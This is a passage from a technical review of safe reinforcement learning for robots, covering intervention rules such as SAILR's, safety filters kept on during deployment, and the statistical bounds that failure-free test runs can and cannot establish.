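Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two robots. A point robot earns reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5 but must keep its horizontal position within 2.5 of the centre. The half-cheetah, a running robot, earns reward for speed but must keep one part of its body at a height between 0.4 and 1. The researchers used ten random seeds for the point robot and eight for the half-cheetah, and compared SAILR with three constrained methods: CPO, a primal-dual algorithm, and a version of the primal-dual algorithm that filters actions using a learned risk estimate.

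On the point robot, SAILR had fewer violations in training than all three, and its policies were safer and earned more reward when they ran without interventions. On the half-cheetah, it had "orders of magnitude fewer" violations in training and performed about as well as CPO in deployment. The paper shows the violations as curves, so there are no exact counts to compare with the other studies.

Safety after training depended on the intervention rule. The one-step rule predicted only the height after the next action. It prevented every violation in training, but the half-cheetah was unsafe without interventions. A rule that planned 16 steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe in deployment.

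Wagener and colleagues then varied the penalty for triggering an intervention. The policy learned to be safe with any penalty above zero under the 16-step rule, but needed a fairly large one under the one-step rule. This supports their suspicion that the one-step rule creates traps, which a small penalty does not deter the policy from entering. Under both rules, larger penalties also made deployment safer and reduced the reward, as their theorem suggests.

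An inaccurate model can also undermine the intervention rule. The point robot has a top speed of 2 and can decelerate at 1, so its stopping distance from top speed is 2²/(2 × 1) = 2. In one experiment, the rule used a model with half the robot's true mass. This model predicts twice the deceleration and a stopping distance of 1, so the backup takes over too late. Violations accumulated during training, and the deployed policy was less safe and earned less reward.

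The remedy was to treat positions within 0.5 of the boundary as partly unsafe. At an outward speed v, the rule now intervenes when the robot is about v²/4 + 0.5 from the boundary, but the robot needs v²/2. The buffer covers the error at speeds up to about 1.4. Violations became much rarer, and training became stable.

### Studies that leave the filter on

*Safety Filtering While Training* warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it. The experiments, on a small quadrotor in simulation and in the real world, keep the filter on during evaluation, so they do not measure this. They compare three changes to training: filtering the actions, penalising corrections, and starting each episode in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. Together, these changes eliminated violations in training, reduced the number of steps needed to learn, and made flight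 better and smoother with the filter on. Of the penalties tried, the squared size of the correction worked best. Sun and colleagues preferred the imaginary cost, but they judged penalties by cost without the filter, so the two findings do not conflict.

The paper recommends the penalty to reduce dependence on the filter, but cautions that even a converged policy may propose unsafe actions. Training without the filter and then deploying with it also causes trouble. A physical drone whose policy was trained this way followed its path poorly.

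In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) also deploy the policy and the filter together. Their method learns a model of the robot from data and uses it to train a filter that avoids failures and situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. As the robot collects more data, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter becomes less restrictive. On a cart that balances a pole and a two-legged walker, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established safe methods. The policy is trained to maximize reward with the filter active, so these counts are evidence about the two together, not about the policy alone.

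### What a test without violations can show

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of its runs, independently of each other. The probability that n test runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can reject every p for which this probability is below 5%. The highest remaining value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
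|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The confidence level is 95%, which means that a policy whose failure rate is above the stated bound would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The probability that a policy that passed has a failure rate below the bound also depends on how plausible high failure rates were before the test, so it need not be 95%.

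S-3PO's unfiltered tests lasted 10,000 steps, and an episode can last up to 1,000. Ten full-length episodes without a violation would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% per episode. Counting steps instead of episodes gives the same limit, even if every step were an independent trial. In that case, 10,000 steps without a violation would only bound the failure rate per step at 0.03%, which allows a failure rate of up to 26% over 1,000 steps.

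The tests probably contained more than ten episodes, because some episodes seem to have ended early. In the task with four pillars, S-3PO's mean unfiltered cost was 0.0114. Costs in this task are whole numbers, so if this is a plain average over the episodes of two seeds, at least one seed had 44 or more episodes. A single step of contact in 44 episodes for one seed, and none for the other, would give this figure, so one step may be the whole difference between 0.0114 and zero. Even a test of 44 episodes with no contact would leave a failure rate of up to 6.6% possible.

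The tests after earlier epochs do not add to this sample, because they ran different policies.

Yang and colleagues used 1,000 random environments, which allows a much more precise estimate of the failure rate. Their best unfiltered policy failed in 73 of them, so its true failure rate is probably between 6% and 9%. This is the most informative of the three tests, even though the result looks worse than zero failures.

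With ISSA and an accurate model, a designer can also apply the formula to interventions while the filter is on. If the filter doesn't intervene in a thousand runs, the designer can bound the unfiltered failure rate at 0.3% without putting the robot at risk.

All these bounds apply to a single trained policy. How reliably a method produces safe policies is a separate question, for which the sample size is the number of training runs. If ten seeds all produced a perfectly safe policy, up to 26% of future training runs could still produce an unsafe one. With two seeds, as for S-3PO, the bound is 78%.

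The formula also assumes that test runs resemble runs in deployment. A million failure-free runs in a simulator do not bound the failure rate of a physical robot whose wheels are larger than the simulated ones.

### Why testing cannot cover every trajectory

However large n is, 3/n stays above zero. For any number of tests, there is an unsafe policy that would probably pass them all.

Suppose the line robot starts at a random position between 0 and 10. A faulty policy acts like the careful one, moving 3 or the remaining distance to 10, whichever is smaller, except between 8.000 and 8.001, where it always proposes 3 and sends the robot over the drop. The robot can start in that interval or reach it in steps of 3 from just above 2 or just above 5, so about 3 runs in 10,000 fail. The faulty policy has a 74% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and its record would then match a safe policy's. More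 tests would probably expose this fault, but they would miss the same fault in a narrower interval.

Even a failure rate of exactly zero would give only an almost-sure guarantee, because the policy could still misbehave at position 8 itself.

If the number of possible runs is finite, testing all of them can prove that a policy is safe on every trajectory. For example, if a deterministic robot in a deterministic world always starts from one of four charging stations and its episodes have a fixed length, four runs cover everything it can do.

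With infinitely many starting states, the designer needs an assumption that connects the tested runs to the others. Suppose that moving the start changes a run's highest safety index by at most five times the distance moved. If a run's index never exceeds −0.1, then the index of any run starting within 0.02 of it never exceeds 0, so those runs are safe too. If 250 runs with evenly spaced starts between 0 and 10 all stay at or below −0.1, every start in between is safe as well.

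The faulty policy breaks this assumption because its behaviour jumps at 8. No set of test runs can confirm that a policy has no such jump, so the factor of five must come from an analysis of the policy and the dynamics. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of state variables. At the same spacing, a robot with ten state variables would need 250¹⁰ runs, or about 10²⁴.
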